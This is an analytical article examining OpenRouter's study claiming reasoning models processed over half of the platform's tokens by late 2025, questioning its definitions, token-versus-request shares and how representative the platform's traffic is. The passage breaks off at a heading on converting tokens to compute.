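# The share of LLM tokens processed by reasoning models on OpenRouter

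## What did the OpenRouter study measure, and what did it find?

OpenRouter is a company that forwards its customers' requests to hundreds of language models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, December 2025) measured the share of OpenRouter's traffic, in tokens, that goes to reasoning models. That share was negligible in the first months of 2025 and exceeded half by November. The result depends on what a token is and on which models count as reasoning models.

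### Tokens, reasoning models and routing

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. Providers bill by the token, usually at one price for prompt tokens, which the customer sends to the model, and another for completion tokens, which the model generates. A prompt can be far longer than what a person typed. For example, a coding assistant may add whole files and a record of its earlier steps to a one-line instruction.

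A reasoning model generates working before it writes its answer, whereas an ordinary language model starts on the answer with its first token. The model may use this working, which consists of reasoning tokens, to split the problem into steps or to try an approach and drop it. Some models never return these tokens to the customer, who still pays for them because OpenRouter counts them as output tokens (OpenRouter developer documentation, *Reasoning Tokens*). Reasoning models usually generate more tokens than others, so they also use more computation per run (Raschka, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*).

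The study starts with OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI previewed on 12 September 2024 and released in full on 5 December. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, o1 is still autoregressive, meaning that it produces one token at a time, each based on those before it. Aubakirova and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they describe o1 as a departure from autoregressive inference. The difference was in the training, which taught the model to make good use of a long stretch of working. This working appears in the records as completion tokens like any others, which makes it easy to count.

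Many later models are hybrids, whose reasoning customers can adjust or switch off. On OpenRouter, they do this with an effort setting. At the highest level, reasoning may take up about 95 percent of the output limit, while "none" disables reasoning.

A developer using OpenRouter buys credit, writes software against a single interface and normally names the model for each request. OpenRouter describes the choice of model and the choice of provider to serve it as independent decisions. The choice of provider matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can download their parameters and several companies may run the same one. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the service passes the request on, tries another provider if the first returns an error, receives the token count and deducts the cost from the customer's credit. It keeps the time, the model and the token counts,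 but not the text, unless the customer agrees to logging in return for a 1 percent discount.

### From request records to a weekly share

The study analyzed these records. Malika Aubakirova of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, designed and carried out the analysis and prepared the paper. Anjney Midha, also of a16z, guided its framing, and the other three authors, Alex Atallah, Chris Clark and Justin Summerville, work at OpenRouter. OpenRouter presented the study as a partnership with a16z in its announcement, *The 2025 State of AI Report* (2025).

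OpenRouter's partner in the study, a16z, had also led the company's funding round, according to *Investing in OpenRouter* (Midha, 2025). A press release from OpenRouter (2025) put the combined seed and Series A financing at $40 million, with Menlo Ventures as the other lead. An undated a16z profile, *Anjney Midha*, lists a seat on OpenRouter's board. (The payments company Stripe has since signed a deal to buy OpenRouter, as a16z announced in *OpenRouter & Stripe* (Casado, 2026).) Both organisations therefore stood to benefit from a picture of fast-growing and sophisticated demand, and the study does not mention the investment among its limitations. This is no reason to distrust the token counts, which OpenRouter needs for billing, but the step from those counts to a headline deserves close scrutiny.

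The data set has one record for each request and covers billions of requests over about two years. Each record includes the time, the model, the provider, the token counts and performance measures such as latency. It also shows, for example, whether the customer cancelled the request and whether the request invoked tool calling, which lets a model ask outside software to do something. The authors never saw the prompts or answers. Most of their model-level analysis covers 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, so it starts a month before the full release of o1, when few reasoning models were on the market.

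From here the calculation takes three steps:

1. Assign every request to a week, by Coordinated Universal Time.
2. Add up the prompt and completion tokens of all the requests in that week.
3. Add up the prompt and completion tokens of the requests that went to reasoning models, and divide by the first total.

The sum includes every token that a reasoning model handles, with reasoning tokens counted as part of the completion. So the result is not the share of tokens spent on reasoning, and the study notes this under its chart.

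The "more than half" figure is a share of the tokens processed in a single week, not of the 100 trillion tokens in the study's subtitle. It holds only for the end of the thirteen-month period. Since the share climbed from almost nothing, its average over the whole period must be lower than its level in the final weeks.

The study has less data on what people use models for than on which models they use. OpenRouter classified only a random sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses by task. The classifier sends at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt to a Google service, which returns topics with confidence scores between 0 and 1. OpenRouter drops topics that score below 0.5, and Aubakirova and colleagues group the rest under headings such as programming, roleplay and translation. Consistent labels begin only in May 2025, so it is odd that the study also gives a programming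 share, about 11 percent of tokens, for "early 2025". These problems don't affect the reasoning-model share, which requires only model names and token counts. But any attempt to explain its rise by a rise in programming can use labels for only about half of the period.

### The rise and the authors' explanation

Aubakirova and colleagues plot the weekly share, which rises steadily from early 2025. In the text they write that it "now exceeds fifty percent", but they don't give an exact value or the date it passed that mark. A second chart ranks the reasoning models by token volume in the most recent data. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from Elon Musk's xAI, comes first, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The leading group also includes Grok 4 Fast, another xAI model, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first,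 and the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 were also near the top.

Reasoning models could gain share without customers abandoning ordinary models, because total traffic was growing. In *State of AI*, a launch post for the study, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) wrote that OpenRouter had grown from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion, and had lately handled over 1 trillion a day. If total traffic grows tenfold while ordinary models fall from nearly all of it to half, those models still process about five times as many tokens as before. The rising share does show that reasoning models accounted for a large part of the growth.

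The OpenRouter study offers two explanations for the growing use of reasoning models. The supply-side explanation is that more capable systems such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 raised expectations of what step-by-step reasoning could do. The demand-side explanation is that users increasingly prefer models that can keep track of a task, follow several steps of logic and support agents, which are programs in which a model plans and acts over many steps instead of answering once.

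The supply-side examples fit the data poorly. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September and Gemini 3 in the second half of November, so none of them can account for the climb in the first half of the year, and Gemini 3 had barely two weeks to affect the figures. None of the three appears in the leading group either. The models that do appear there suggest a simpler explanation, which the study partly gives when it attributes xAI's gains to an aggressive rollout and competitive prices.

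Token counts cannot establish the demand-side explanation, though it may well be right. By 2025 the leading developers were building reasoning into most of their new models. A customer who wanted Google's strongest model that summer got Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons whether or not the customer wants it to. That customer's tokens count toward the share just as much as those of someone who chose a model because it reasons. The authors acknowledge that their data are observational and reflect availability and price as well as preference, but their conclusions are much less cautious.

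The authors conclude that reasoning models "are becoming the default path for real workloads", and that their share is a leading indicator of how people want to use AI. The first claim is a fair description of where OpenRouter's tokens were going, but the second is a conjecture. A leading indicator has to change before the thing it predicts, and the authors do not test whether this share does.

### Which models count as reasoning models?

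These results depend on which models Aubakirova and colleagues count as "reasoning-optimized," but they neither list those models nor give a test for identifying them. Everyone would count o1 and DeepSeek R1. The omission matters a great deal for hybrid models, whose reasoning can be switched off, because the paper does not explain how it treats requests made with reasoning off.

The reasoning share depends on whether the analyst classifies tokens by model or by request. In a hypothetical example, 25 of every 100 tokens go through models that always reason, 30 through hybrids and 45 through ordinary models, and customers switch reasoning on for a third of the hybrid traffic. Classifying by model gives a share of 55 percent, while classifying by request gives 35 percent. Both measures are defensible, but only classifying by model supports the headline.

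No Claude model is in the study's leading group of reasoning models, which hints at which rule the study used but does not settle it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models of 2025 were hybrids that reasoned only when the developer asked for it. They were also very popular on OpenRouter. Anthropic took around 60 percent of all spending on programming requests in November, when programming made up more than half of all tokens. The study may have left these hybrids out, or counted only the requests that had reasoning switched on. Or Claude may be missing because it is expensive, so a large share of spending can mean a much smaller share of tokens. If the study left Claude out but counted Gemini 2.5 Flash, another hybrid, then the line between the two groups of models is somewhat arbitrary, and the published share could as easily be too low as too high.

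OpenRouter could now define reasoning models more clearly. Its current documentation describes a record, *ModelReasoning*, for each model that can reason, with fields for whether reasoning is on by default and whether the customer can turn it off. An analyst with these fields and the count of reasoning tokens in each request could publish the share under several definitions. The different editions of the study describe the reasoning result in the same words, so comparing them does not clarify which definition it used. They differ only in smaller details, such as the number of providers, which is over 70 on the web page and over 60 in the PDF from Aubakirova and colleagues.

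The study also doesn't specify whether its weekly share of reasoning tokens includes free traffic. Its ranking of the leading reasoning models excludes "free launch access", meaning the use of new models during a period when the developer charges nothing. Free use was substantial enough that the study omits xAI, which gave models away for a time, from a chart on programming requests. Free use of a reasoning model adds the same number of tokens to the reasoning total and the overall total, which raises the share. If paid traffic alone gave a share of 45 percent, free reasoning traffic equal to a tenth of the paid total would raise it to 50 percent.

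## Does half of all tokens mean half of all use, or half spent on reasoning?

The headline measure, the reasoning-model share, is the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by reasoning models, including prompts and answers as well as reasoning. Even if it was exactly half in November 2025, however reasoning models are defined, it would not follow that half of all tokens were reasoning tokens or that customers used a reasoning model for half of their requests. The reasoning-token share counts only reasoning tokens, and the request share counts each request once, regardless of length. The study reports only the reasoning-model share, but its averages are enough to set an upper limit on the reasoning-token share and to narrow the possible range of the request share.

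### How much of the total was reasoning?

Aubakirova and colleagues report that between early 2024 and late 2025 the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average completion from about 150 to 400. Since reasoning tokens are part of the completion, they can make up at most 400 of the roughly 6,400 tokens in an average request, or about 6 percent. The same limit applies to all tokens combined, because the total is the average multiplied by the number of requests.

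Elsewhere, the paper gives the average request, prompt and completion together, as just over 5,400 tokens. This is less than the sum of 6,000 and 400, and the paper gives no reason for the gap. With 5,400 as the total, the ceiling rises to about 7 percent.

The reasoning-token share must be lower, since completions also contain the answers. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the growth in output mostly to reasoning tokens. If answers stayed at 150 tokens and the whole increase of 250 was reasoning, then reasoning tokens made up about 4 percent of all tokens when reasoning models handled half of them.

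Most of the tokens in the headline figure are therefore prompt tokens. The average request has 6,400 tokens, and half of that is 3,200. Even if reasoning models had generated every completion token on the platform, 2,800 of those 3,200 tokens, or seven-eighths, would have been prompt tokens.

The ceiling of 6 or 7 percent applies only to newly generated reasoning. Some prompt tokens are also reasoning, because OpenRouter lets developers send a model's earlier reasoning back to it with the next request. This helps the model continue where it left off after pausing to call a tool, but the text then counts a second time, as part of the prompt.

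### From tokens to requests

To get from a token share to a request share, one has to know how much longer the requests to reasoning models are. Let *r* be the share of requests that go to reasoning models, and suppose that such a request uses *k* times as many tokens as any other, on average. If the other requests average one unit of tokens each, reasoning models account for *rk* units and the rest for 1 − *r*. The token share *s* is then

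*s* = *rk* / (*rk* + 1 − *r*)

and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*s*/*k*) / (*s*/*k* + 1 − *s*).

When *s* is one half, this reduces to *r* = 1/(1 + *k*), so *r* depends only on *k*, which Aubakirova and colleagues do not report. Three hypothetical cases show how much *r* varies with *k*.

| Case, with a token share of one half | Tokens per reasoning-model request | Tokens per other request | *k* | Request share |
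|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompts; completions of 1,500 and 150 tokens | 1,600 | 250 | 6.4 | 14% |
| 6,000-token prompts; completions of 1,500 and 150 tokens | 7,500 | 6,150 | 1.22 | 45% |
| Coding on reasoning models, other tasks on other models | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 20% |

In the first two cases, the reasoning model generates ten times as many tokens as the ordinary one. This makes the whole request more than six times as long when the prompt is short, but only about a fifth longer when the prompt is 6,000 tokens.

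The 6,000-token case still exaggerates the effect of extra output, because it implies an average completion of about 760 tokens, nearly twice the study's figure. By the study's averages, reasoning models account for 3,200 of the 6,400 tokens in an average request. At least 2,800 of these are prompt tokens, even if reasoning models generated all 400 completion tokens. If their prompts are as long as those sent to other models, 6,000 tokens on average, reasoning models must receive at least 2,800/6,000, or 47 percent, of all requests. Their share of requests can therefore be far below their share of tokens only if they receive longer prompts.

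Prompts differ in length mainly because of coding. Programming requests routinely contain more than 20,000 prompt tokens, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that they average three to four times the length of general-purpose prompts. If reasoning models had done all of the programming and nothing else, *k* would have been 3 to 4 and their share of requests 20 to 25 percent.

The real split in use was surely less neat. Grok Code Fast 1, the leading reasoning model, is a coding model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general-purpose one. The study does not define a reasoning model, so Claude, which accounted for most of the spending on programming, may or may not count as one. If Claude's long coding prompts count as ordinary traffic, *k* could be below 1, in which case reasoning models would have received more than half of all requests.

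### Were reasoning models far from a majority of prompts?

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the headline. He said that reasoning models use 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as other models, and that they were still far from handling a majority of prompts.

On easy questions, a reasoning model can plausibly generate many times as much output as an ordinary model. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, in which the AI company Nous Research compared how many tokens different models use, reports that reasoning models spent hundreds of tokens on average on simple knowledge questions. An ordinary model can answer many such questions in a few words. Suppose the answer takes 5 tokens and the reasoning takes 500. The reasoning model then generates about 100 times as many tokens. But if both models first have to read a 6,000-token prompt, the reasoning model's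 request is only 8 percent longer in total. In that case, if reasoning models processed half of all tokens, they would be handling 48 percent of requests.

Lambert is right that a share of tokens is not a share of prompts, and his conclusion would follow on a service where people mostly type short questions. On OpenRouter, however, the extra output from reasoning could only have lowered reasoning models' share of requests from 50 percent to about 47. The share may well have been lower, but the cause would then be long prompts rather than long reasoning. For the share to fall below a tenth, requests to reasoning models would have had to average more than 32,000 tokens and all others less than about 3,600. This is possible only if nearly all of the reasoning models' traffic came from coding agents or other uses that process as much text.

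### Agents, repeated prompts and the "median" request

A later paper, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), uses a larger set of OpenRouter's records, which the company licensed to the three economists. It tests whether stocks whose prices move with the growth of AI use go on to earn higher returns. The data cover 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026, with totals for each account, model and day. Over that period, weekly traffic grew from 11.4 billion tokens to 15.6 trillion.

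Borri and colleagues plot three quantities as shares of all tokens:

- agentic tokens, meaning all the tokens in requests that end with the model calling an external tool
- cached tokens, which are prompt tokens whose processing the provider reuses from an earlier request, at a lower cost
- reasoning tokens

The agentic and cached shares both rose from near zero in 2024 to roughly two-fifths to a half by the end of the period, with the agentic share reaching 52.2 percent in the last full week. The reasoning-token share rose far more slowly. The paper's text gives no figure for it, but a slow rise is consistent with the low ceiling from the earlier study. The starting points are somewhat uncertain because the records include these quantities only from when OpenRouter began logging them.

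The three shares overlap, so adding them together counts some tokens more than once. Borri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the temperature in Rome. The model reads its standing instructions from the cache, generates reasoning tokens to plan its steps, and calls a weather service. Every token in the request that ends with the call counts as agentic, including the cached and reasoning tokens.

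The large cached share also shows how a token total can grow without much new text. When an agent works on 20,000 tokens of code in ten steps and sends the code each time, the code adds 200,000 tokens to the total, although the customer supplied it once. If the agent runs on a reasoning model, all 200,000 count toward the reasoning-model share.

Borri and colleagues also publish request shares next to token shares, but for closed and open-weight models rather than for reasoning models and others. In the first week of 2024, closed models received 9.4 percent of requests and 15.6 percent of tokens, so their requests were on average about 1.8 times as long as those to open-weight models. By the week of 13 April 2026, they received 54.8 percent of requests but only 51.6 percent of tokens, so their requests were about 12 percent shorter than those to open-weight models. The ratio *k* can evidently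 change a great deal in two years and can cross 1. Assuming a value for reasoning models would therefore be unwise, and it is unnecessary because OpenRouter could calculate the value from the same kind of records.

In the original study, Aubakirova and colleagues write that the median request "is no longer a simple question or isolated instruction" but part of an agent-like loop. They describe "a typical interaction" in much the same way in the launch post. The claim about the median is true only if at least half of all requests are part of such a loop. But their evidence consists of token shares and average lengths, and neither can establish this.

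If 80 of every 100 requests were simple questions of 1,000 tokens each and the other 20 were steps in an agent's work, at 28,000 tokens each, the average request would have 6,400 tokens, as in the study. Agents would account for 87.5 percent of all tokens, but the median request would still be a simple question of 1,000 tokens. The published averages are consistent with this example.

Even in April 2026, when agentic tokens made up 52.2 percent of the total, the claim about the median was doubtful. With *s* at 0.522, the formula gives a request share below one half if *k* exceeds 1.09, so agentic requests were still a minority if they were just 10 percent longer than the rest. However, this count misses some of the agents' work, because the last request in a loop normally ends with an answer, not a tool call. The claim may therefore have become true by then, but the 2025 data did not show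 it.

If "use" means people rather than requests, a token share is an even worse guide, because it mostly reflects what the heaviest users do. On days when an account was active, it used an average of 1.2 million tokens, but the median was about 79,000, even after Borri and colleagues capped the most extreme values. The average number of requests was 110 and the median was 16. A tenth of these account-days involved more than 1.7 million tokens, over 20 times the median.

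### What the measure separates in December 2026

In early 2025, saying that a token had gone through a reasoning model at least had a definite meaning, because few models could reason and most of the traffic went to models that could not. By December 2026 this had changed. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the ten most used models handled about 147 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, more than the study's subtitle claims for its whole data set.

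DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, holds the first two places. An updated version from 17 October handled 77.8 trillion tokens and the original release 13 trillion. GLM 5.3 Flash, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, came third with 12.6 trillion. The three together account for 70 percent of the top ten's tokens.

All three models can reason. OpenRouter's model page, *DeepSeek* (2026), lists test scores for a non-reasoning mode of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which makes it a hybrid. The October version changes only the weights and keeps the original's architecture and prompt format, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The provider Doubleword's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists reasoning as a capability of GLM 5.3 Flash, with six levels of effort from "minimal" to "max". The scores on OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page, from the testing firm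 Artificial Analysis, are for the highest level.

Classifying tokens by model therefore gives reasoning models at least 70 percent of the top ten's tokens, even if none of the other seven models can reason, and 100 percent if they all can. Classifying by request, according to whether reasoning was switched on, could give a much lower share. The two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash account for 62 percent of the top ten's tokens, so if customers always switched its reasoning off, the share could not exceed 38 percent.

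Some hybrids have reasoning off by default, so customers don't have to switch it off themselves. Recent hybrids from the French company Mistral reason only if the developer asks them to, according to the documentation for Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Mistral's earlier Magistral models always reasoned, but the company retired them in 2026 and now redirects requests for them to the hybrids. A developer whose old software still requests Magistral may therefore get a model that can reason but does not. An analyst who classifies tokens by model would count that developer's tokens as reasoning traffic both before and after the change.

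The amount of reasoning also varies with the effort setting, but the reasoning-model share counts all of a request's tokens at any setting. The reasoning-token share would reflect this variation. It also avoids the problem of hybrid models, since a model with its reasoning off adds no reasoning tokens.

A reasoning-model share close to 100 percent would mainly show that developers now build reasoning into nearly everything they sell. It would no longer help distinguish coding agents from chatbots, or hard problems from easy ones. OpenRouter seems to have moved on to other measures. On its data page, the company summarizes its report for October 2026 as covering token volume, open-weight models, prices, agentic traffic, customer retention and providers, without mentioning a reasoning-model share.

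## How well does OpenRouter's traffic represent AI use as a whole?

Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's traffic "a representative cross-section" of how people use language models and "a representative lens" on large-scale use. But they write in their limitations section that one platform gives only a partial view, and that their data exclude enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems. Yet the heading above their reasoning result, "Reasoning Models Now Represent Half of All Usage", doesn't mention OpenRouter.

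The reasoning-model share on OpenRouter is a good estimate for AI use as a whole if reasoning models process about the same share of tokens elsewhere. This could be true even if OpenRouter's traffic is unrepresentative in other ways.

### OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2 percent of the world's tokens in spring 2026. The platform was processing about 100 trillion tokens a month in May, and Google had disclosed a monthly figure of 3,200 trillion. They added an allowance for the other large providers to Google's figure and arrived at a world total of 5,000 to 7,000 trillion, which puts OpenRouter's share between 1.4 and 2 percent.

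The "about 2 percent" figure is thus the top of the source's own range. The share also depends on the month. OpenRouter handled 15.6 trillion tokens in the last week of the data, in April. That rate is about 67 trillion tokens a month, which would give a share of 1.0 to 1.3 percent.

Estimates for 2025 are lower. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1 percent of the inference market, excluding subscription chatbots. Their dollar figures imply a share of 0.3 to 0.5 percent. They estimate that OpenRouter customers could have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025 by switching to open-weight models, or 57 to 80 percent of all spending there, which puts total spending at about $180 million. Their three estimates of the whole market range from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion.

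OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens may have grown since. OpenRouter processed 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). That would be 2 percent of the world's tokens only if the world total were about 40 quadrillion a month, roughly six to eight times the estimate for May. The current share is uncertain without a world total for the autumn.

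OpenRouter's customers choose to use it, so its tokens are not a random sample of the world's. If they were, its small share of traffic would not matter, because 2 percent of several quadrillion tokens is a very large sample. Without a random sample, if reasoning models handle half of the tokens on a platform with 2 percent of the world's traffic, their share of the world's tokens could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, based on arithmetic alone.

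### Why researchers use the data anyway

Other sources of data on AI use also have serious gaps. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has data only on its own customers, and most research on how companies use AI relies on surveys, in which people report what they think they use. OpenRouter's records show which models customers actually ran, across nearly every developer that sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. Borri and colleagues add that data from many developers are less likely to reflect any one developer's release schedule or marketing.

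Economists have used OpenRouter's data extensively. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected figures from its public pages to study prices and competition. A later article with the same main title, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, also uses OpenRouter data. These researchers make weaker claims about how well the platform represents AI use than OpenRouter's own study does. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating its market shares as global ones, and Borri and colleagues write that it probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users.

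A skewed sample can still support a conclusion if the skew works against it. Nagle and Yue, for example, argue that customers use open-weight models less than the models' price and performance would justify. People who choose OpenRouter are probably more willing than others to try such models, so if they underuse them, the rest of the market probably does so even more. This argument doesn't work for the reasoning-model share, because some biases raise it and others lower it.

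### Chat apps and direct customers

The largest omission from OpenRouter's records is the use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through their developers' own apps and websites. In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Some of the increase probably came from OpenAI's changes rather than users' choices, since with GPT-5 ChatGPT began switching automatically to reasoning for questions that called for it.

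Well under half of ChatGPT users were using reasoning models while the reasoning share on OpenRouter was climbing toward half. The gap could be much smaller when measured in tokens, because chat prompts are often short. If a reasoning message used 6.4 times as many tokens as any other message, as in the earlier example with 100-token prompts, 7 percent of messages would account for 33 percent of tokens, and 24 percent of messages for 67 percent. The ratio is lower in real chats because the app usually sends the earlier conversation along with each new message. Leaving out the chat apps therefore almost certainly made reasoning's share of requests on OpenRouter higher than its share worldwide in 2025. It probably made the token share too high as well, but by less.

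In its December 2025 report on enterprise AI, OpenAI also said that the average business customer's use of reasoning tokens had grown about 320-fold in a year. This suggests that the rise was not limited to OpenRouter. It is little evidence of how much reasoning models were used, because a quantity that starts near zero can grow 320-fold and still be small.

The other large omission is customers who buy API access directly from a developer or a cloud company. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, compare OpenRouter with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They report that Azure's service for AI models processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year. They describe OpenRouter's customers as mainly app developers, disproportionately young and startup-oriented, and say Azure's are likely to include more established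 companies.

On both platforms, most tokens went to models well below the best available. On OpenRouter in December 2025, nine-tenths of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of test results, while the best model scored above 0.7.

Azure's customers seem to have been more settled in their choice of model than OpenRouter's. In any given month, more than half of the firms on Azure used only one model, and most of the others used a single model for over 90 percent of their usage. On OpenRouter, the average account has used more than five models, according to Borri and colleagues, and seven in ten accounts have used at least two providers. The comparison is rough, because the OpenRouter figures cover more than two years and Azure offered few widely used models other than OpenAI's. Still, people who choose a service that makes switching easy probably switch sooner.

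Fast switching to new models can raise the reasoning-model share, because the newest model can often reason even if customers chose it for something else. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter almost token for token. If the study counted hybrids like Claude 3.7 Sonnet as reasoning models, this upgrade alone raised the share, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not reason. More cautious companies would have upgraded later, so this effect probably made OpenRouter's share higher than the wider API market's.

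Direct traffic also includes the developers' own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which send very long requests to recent models. Because these agents are absent from OpenRouter, its data could understate reasoning models' share of all tokens. Azure's records would help to check this, since they include reasoning tokens for some models, but none of the six main findings of Demirer and colleagues concerns reasoning.

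### Coding, roleplay and self-hosted models

Programming grew from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 percent in November. Demirer and colleagues, using the platform's public pages, put it at nearly half, with roleplay and technology at about 15 percent each. They caution that this mix probably does not match AI use in the wider economy. It also differs from ChatGPT use, where OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that programming accounted for only about 4 percent of messages.

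Suppose reasoning models handle 70 percent of programming tokens and 30 percent of all others. Their overall share is 50 percent if programming makes up half of all tokens, but 38 percent if it makes up a fifth, even if people use the same models for each task.

It is plausible but unproven that programmers use reasoning models more than others do. Supporting this, the leading reasoning model on OpenRouter was a coding model, and programmers chose the most capable models of any group. The models they used scored an average of 0.51 on the index of test results, compared with 0.32 for those used in translation. But if the study left out Claude, reasoning models may have had a smaller share of programming than of other tasks. In that case, the large amount of programming on OpenRouter would make the headline figure too low.

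The growth of programming alone cannot explain the rise in the reasoning-model share. Suppose reasoning models had 2 percent of all tokens when programming had 11 percent. Even if all of their tokens were for programming, they handled only 2/11, or 18 percent, of programming tokens. If that proportion had stayed the same while programming grew to half of the total, the reasoning-model share would have reached only 9 percent. Most of the rise must have come from a shift toward reasoning models within programming, other tasks, or both. OpenRouter's tilt toward programmers is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the level of the share than its rise.

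Roleplay probably has the opposite effect, because a story or a chat with an invented character seldom needs the step-by-step reasoning that a mathematical problem does. Roleplay accounts for about 52 percent of the tokens of open-weight models, which Aubakirova and colleagues attribute partly to looser content filters. Open-weight models processed between a quarter and a third of all tokens in late 2025, so roleplay on these models made up roughly 13 to 17 percent of the total. If 15 percent of tokens were roleplay and none of them went to reasoning models, an overall reasoning share of 50 percent would mean a share of 59 percent among the remaining tokens.

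The true effect must be smaller, because some roleplay went to reasoning models. Roleplay and casual conversation often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's traffic, and DeepSeek R1 was for a time one of the most used reasoning models on the platform.

OpenRouter's data excludes models that people run on their own machines. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from the company Mozilla.ai, cites this gap in objecting to the study's finding that small models are losing share. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters can run on an ordinary laptop or a consumer graphics card, so much of their use never reaches a paid service. The article considers it highly probable that people use them widely for jobs such as on-device translation, summarizing and processing private data. The objection is sound, although the article offers no measurements and promotes a Mozilla.ai product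 that tracks local use.

These jobs rarely need long reasoning, so counting them would probably lower the reasoning-model share. The effect may be small, though, because someone who summarizes a few documents a day on a laptop uses far fewer tokens than a coding agent that sends 20,000 at every step.

### Free models, large accounts and billing addresses

Free offers probably raised reasoning models' share of tokens. xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1 in late August 2025 with subsidized prices and partnerships with coding apps, one of which, Roo Code, offered it free. Within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues found no matching drop in the use of other leading models. Use of Claude Sonnet 4, for example, continued on its previous trend. They conclude that the new model expanded the market.

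If so, its tokens raised the share instead of just moving from one reasoning model to another, though it is unknown how many would have been used at full price. The launch also shows how much one developer can shift the platform's figures. Open-weight models' share fell from 45 percent in August to 25 percent in December, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the popularity of xAI's closed models.

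A single customer can also have a visible effect. Aubakirova and colleagues trace a May 2025 spike in their chart of tool use largely to one sizable account. They do not mention a similar spike in the reasoning-model share, but a customer of plausible size could cause one. To lift the share from 50 to 55 percent, an account that used only reasoning models would have to add about 11 percent to everyone else's traffic. In late November 2025, when OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, that was about 0.8 trillion tokens a week. A large account that used only ordinary models would lower the share.

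OpenRouter infers location from billing details. This doesn't affect reasoning models' worldwide share of tokens, which is calculated without location, but it makes that share harder to correct by weighting each country according to its part in world AI use. By billing location, Singapore accounts for 9.2 percent of tokens, second to the United States and ahead of Germany (7.5 percent) and China (6.0 percent). Singapore has about six million people, so many of these tokens probably belong to companies that pay from there and work elsewhere.

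### How quickly the mix changes

Even a perfect correction for November 2025 would soon have been out of date, because the mix of models on OpenRouter changes quickly. Over the study's thirteen months, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent of weekly tokens, ranging from 1.2 percent to nearly 30. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models led the platform for the thirtieth week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and these six alone processed 111 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent. A year earlier, only one Chinese model, MiniMax M2, was in the top nine.

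The kind of work changed just as fast. OpenRouter now scores its customers' keys, the credentials their software uses to identify itself, and labels some of them as agentic. According to EconoTimes, keys with this label generated 76 percent of tokens in October 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier. The label applies to a whole key rather than to single requests that call a tool, so these figures are not comparable with the agentic share that Borri and colleagues measured. But they suggest that the customers behind the study's headline result differed from those who now generate most of the platform's tokens.

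AI use worldwide probably did not change as much in the same twelve months. OpenRouter's customers can move to a cheaper model by changing the model name in their software, while a company with a contract or a person with a ChatGPT subscription has more reason to stay with their current provider. OpenRouter's traffic may therefore be an early sign of what other users will do, or it may only reflect what people do when switching is easy. Yicai Global notes that customers still pay for models from outside China for high-value tasks.

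OpenRouter's traffic looks very different when measured by spending instead of tokens. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models handled about 21 percent of tokens from May to September 2025 but accounted for only 4 percent of spending. In the week of 14 September, customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models, or 62 percent of the total for the ten largest developers. A reasoning-model share weighted by spending would therefore have depended mostly on whether Claude counted as a reasoning model.

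## What does the figure imply about demand for inference compute?

Inference compute is the computation used to run trained models, as opposed to training them. Reasoning models may not have used half of the compute behind OpenRouter's traffic, even if they processed half of the tokens. The study doesn't report their share of compute, and token counts alone are not enough to calculate it. The compute used for each token depends on the size of the model, whether the model reads or writes the token, and whether the provider has already processed it.

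### From tokens to compute

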